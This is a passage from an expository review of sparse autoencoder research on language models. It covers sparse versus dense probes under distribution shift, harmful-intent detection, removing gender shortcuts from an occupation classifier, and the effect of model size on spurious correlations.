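with nearly all of the f's equal to zero. Suppose that the model had only two activations and that the autoencoder had learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could write the activations (3, 4) as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The training penalizes using many directions or large multiples of them, so it favors the third direction alone. If that direction turned out to be active only on texts about cooking, a person could label it "cooking", a meaning that neither the 3 nor the 4 has on its own. Researchers call these units latents or features, and they label them by looking at the texts that activate them most, often with a language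 model's help.

A sparse probe is a classifier that uses only a few latents. Many researchers expected sparse probes to perform better under distribution shift, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less able to fit accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of uninterpreted numbers.

### Sparse probes on shifted data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this expectation on the language model Gemma 2. For eight of their 113 yes-or-no tasks, they used test texts that differed from the training texts. For example, they translated some texts into other languages and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others. Dense logistic regression generally did better than the sparse probes on the shifted texts.

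The "living room" task shows one way a sparse probe can fail. A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences, but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The label was accurate for English text but didn't mention that limit, so nobody reading the probe would have known about it.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the sparse probes were relying on spurious latents. They asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance to the task and kept only the best. On two tasks this raised the AUROC on shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that the main problem was latents that didn't carry over, even when they were relevant. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a similar case, a latent for refusing requests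 that researchers had identified in chats but that failed on ordinary web text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for a more practically important task, detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into answering harmful requests) and unfamiliar harmless tasks that contained harmful-looking text.

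| Probe | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| One latent | Much worse than dense | Worse than dense |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than dense |

The researchers had predicted the opposite pattern for the last row. To see whether the autoencoder was losing information, they also trained dense probes on its approximate copy of the activations. Compared with a probe on the original activations, AUROC was 0.0018 lower on prompts of the same kind and 0.048 lower on the shifted ones. The information that the autoencoder discards therefore seems unimportant on ordinary test data, but losing it lowers AUROC about 27 times as much after the shift. Training the autoencoder further on chats reduced the drop on shifted prompts only to 0.039.

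Smith and colleagues offer four possible reasons:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't help.
- The autoencoder may learn the right concepts in a blurred form.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from it altogether.
- It may represent spurious patterns just as cleanly as real ones, so a limit on the number of latents gives no preference to the real ones.

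They guess that several of these reasons apply. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 conference, supports the second and third. The researchers tested four leading sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth reason matches the example of the two severity measurements, where a sparse model used the more precise one.

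These experiments compare readable classifiers with unreadable ones, but the two kinds also differ in how many inputs they use and how much information they receive. If part of the signal is lost before it reaches the readable classifier, a dense probe's good performance is not evidence against readability.

The latents were useful for cleaning the data. An early version of the harmful-intent task had questions only among the harmless prompts, and Smith and colleagues noticed this because one of the best latents responded to question marks. They removed this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes they report. The dense probe's near-perfect score may therefore be partly due to the readable latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended with a period. But they could also find it without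 an autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and seeing where it responded most.

### Removing gender from a classifier of occupations

The best result for repair comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from a small language model, Pythia-70M. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

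They repaired the classifier in four steps:

1. They estimated which sparse features had the most influence on its predictions, and found 67.
2. They read the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the occupation. Many of these responded to language about women, for example.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. In one version, they then retrained the edited classifier on the original biased data.

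The table shows how often the classifier's answers were right about occupation, and how often the same answers would have been right as guesses about gender. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on the second measure.

| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Occupation, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
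| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Here people found the shortcut inside the network and removed it, which raised accuracy on the target data by over 26 points before any retraining. They chose the features without using target labels, and the source data couldn't have helped because a gender classifier and an occupation classifier are equally accurate on it. The method depended on people being able to interpret the features. When Marks and colleagues tried to judge individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Even when they used balanced data to pick the neurons, the repair worked much less well.

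*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later replication, argues that the task was too easy. Removing only the 10 features closest to the input, which respond mostly to particular words, gave an accuracy of 85.6%, not far below the result for removing all 55. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on the remaining text was much simpler and did better still, with an accuracy of 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group. Removing this shortcut therefore did not require a sparse autoencoder.

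Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas reading the features could in principle reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected. Marks and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite test this, because they built the shortcut into the data. Their shortcut is also unusually easy to remove by deleting words, since a few words carry most of the information about gender. Signs of a patient's frailty, for example, would be much harder to delete from a hospital's notes word by word.

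According to the replication, follow-up studies on harder datasets found promising results, though still in fairly artificial settings. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller report that removing selected features from the much larger Gemma-2-9B reduced its stereotypes about race, gender and occupation without making it worse at recognizing names. They measured bias and name recognition, not accuracy after a distribution shift.

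*Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that sparse autoencoders may be weak tools for acting on concepts people can already name but strong ones for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. This would reconcile the good and bad results, and it fits the evidence fairly well. Dense probes beat sparse ones at detecting harmful intent, and word deletion beat feature removal for gender, but someone found the question marks by looking through the latents.

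### Network size

Some research cited in this debate compares large networks with small ones, neither of which is readable. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues studied image classifiers trained on data with a spurious correlation, such as water birds that nearly always appear on water. They gave extra weight to the rare cases that break the pattern, such as water birds on land. Making the models larger, well beyond the size needed to fit every training case, improved average accuracy but lowered it on the rare groups.

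Their explanation is that a large model can use the background for most birds and memorize the few exceptions. Once it fits those exceptions perfectly, giving them more weight changes little. A small model can't memorize them all, so the extra weight pushes it toward features of the bird itself. For large models, discarding cases from the common groups until all groups were the same size worked better than reweighting. The finding supports restricting a model's size under those conditions, but the smaller networks were no easier for a person to follow.

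In 2020, Tu and colleagues found that pretrained language models were more robust to spurious correlations than models trained from scratch, because they learned more from the few training cases where the correlation did not hold. This advantage disappeared when such cases were very scarce. The biographies that Marks and colleagues used for training included no male nurses or female professors, and their classifier learned gender even though it was built on a pretrained model. With no such cases to reweight, a person had to decide whether the classifier should use gender or profession.
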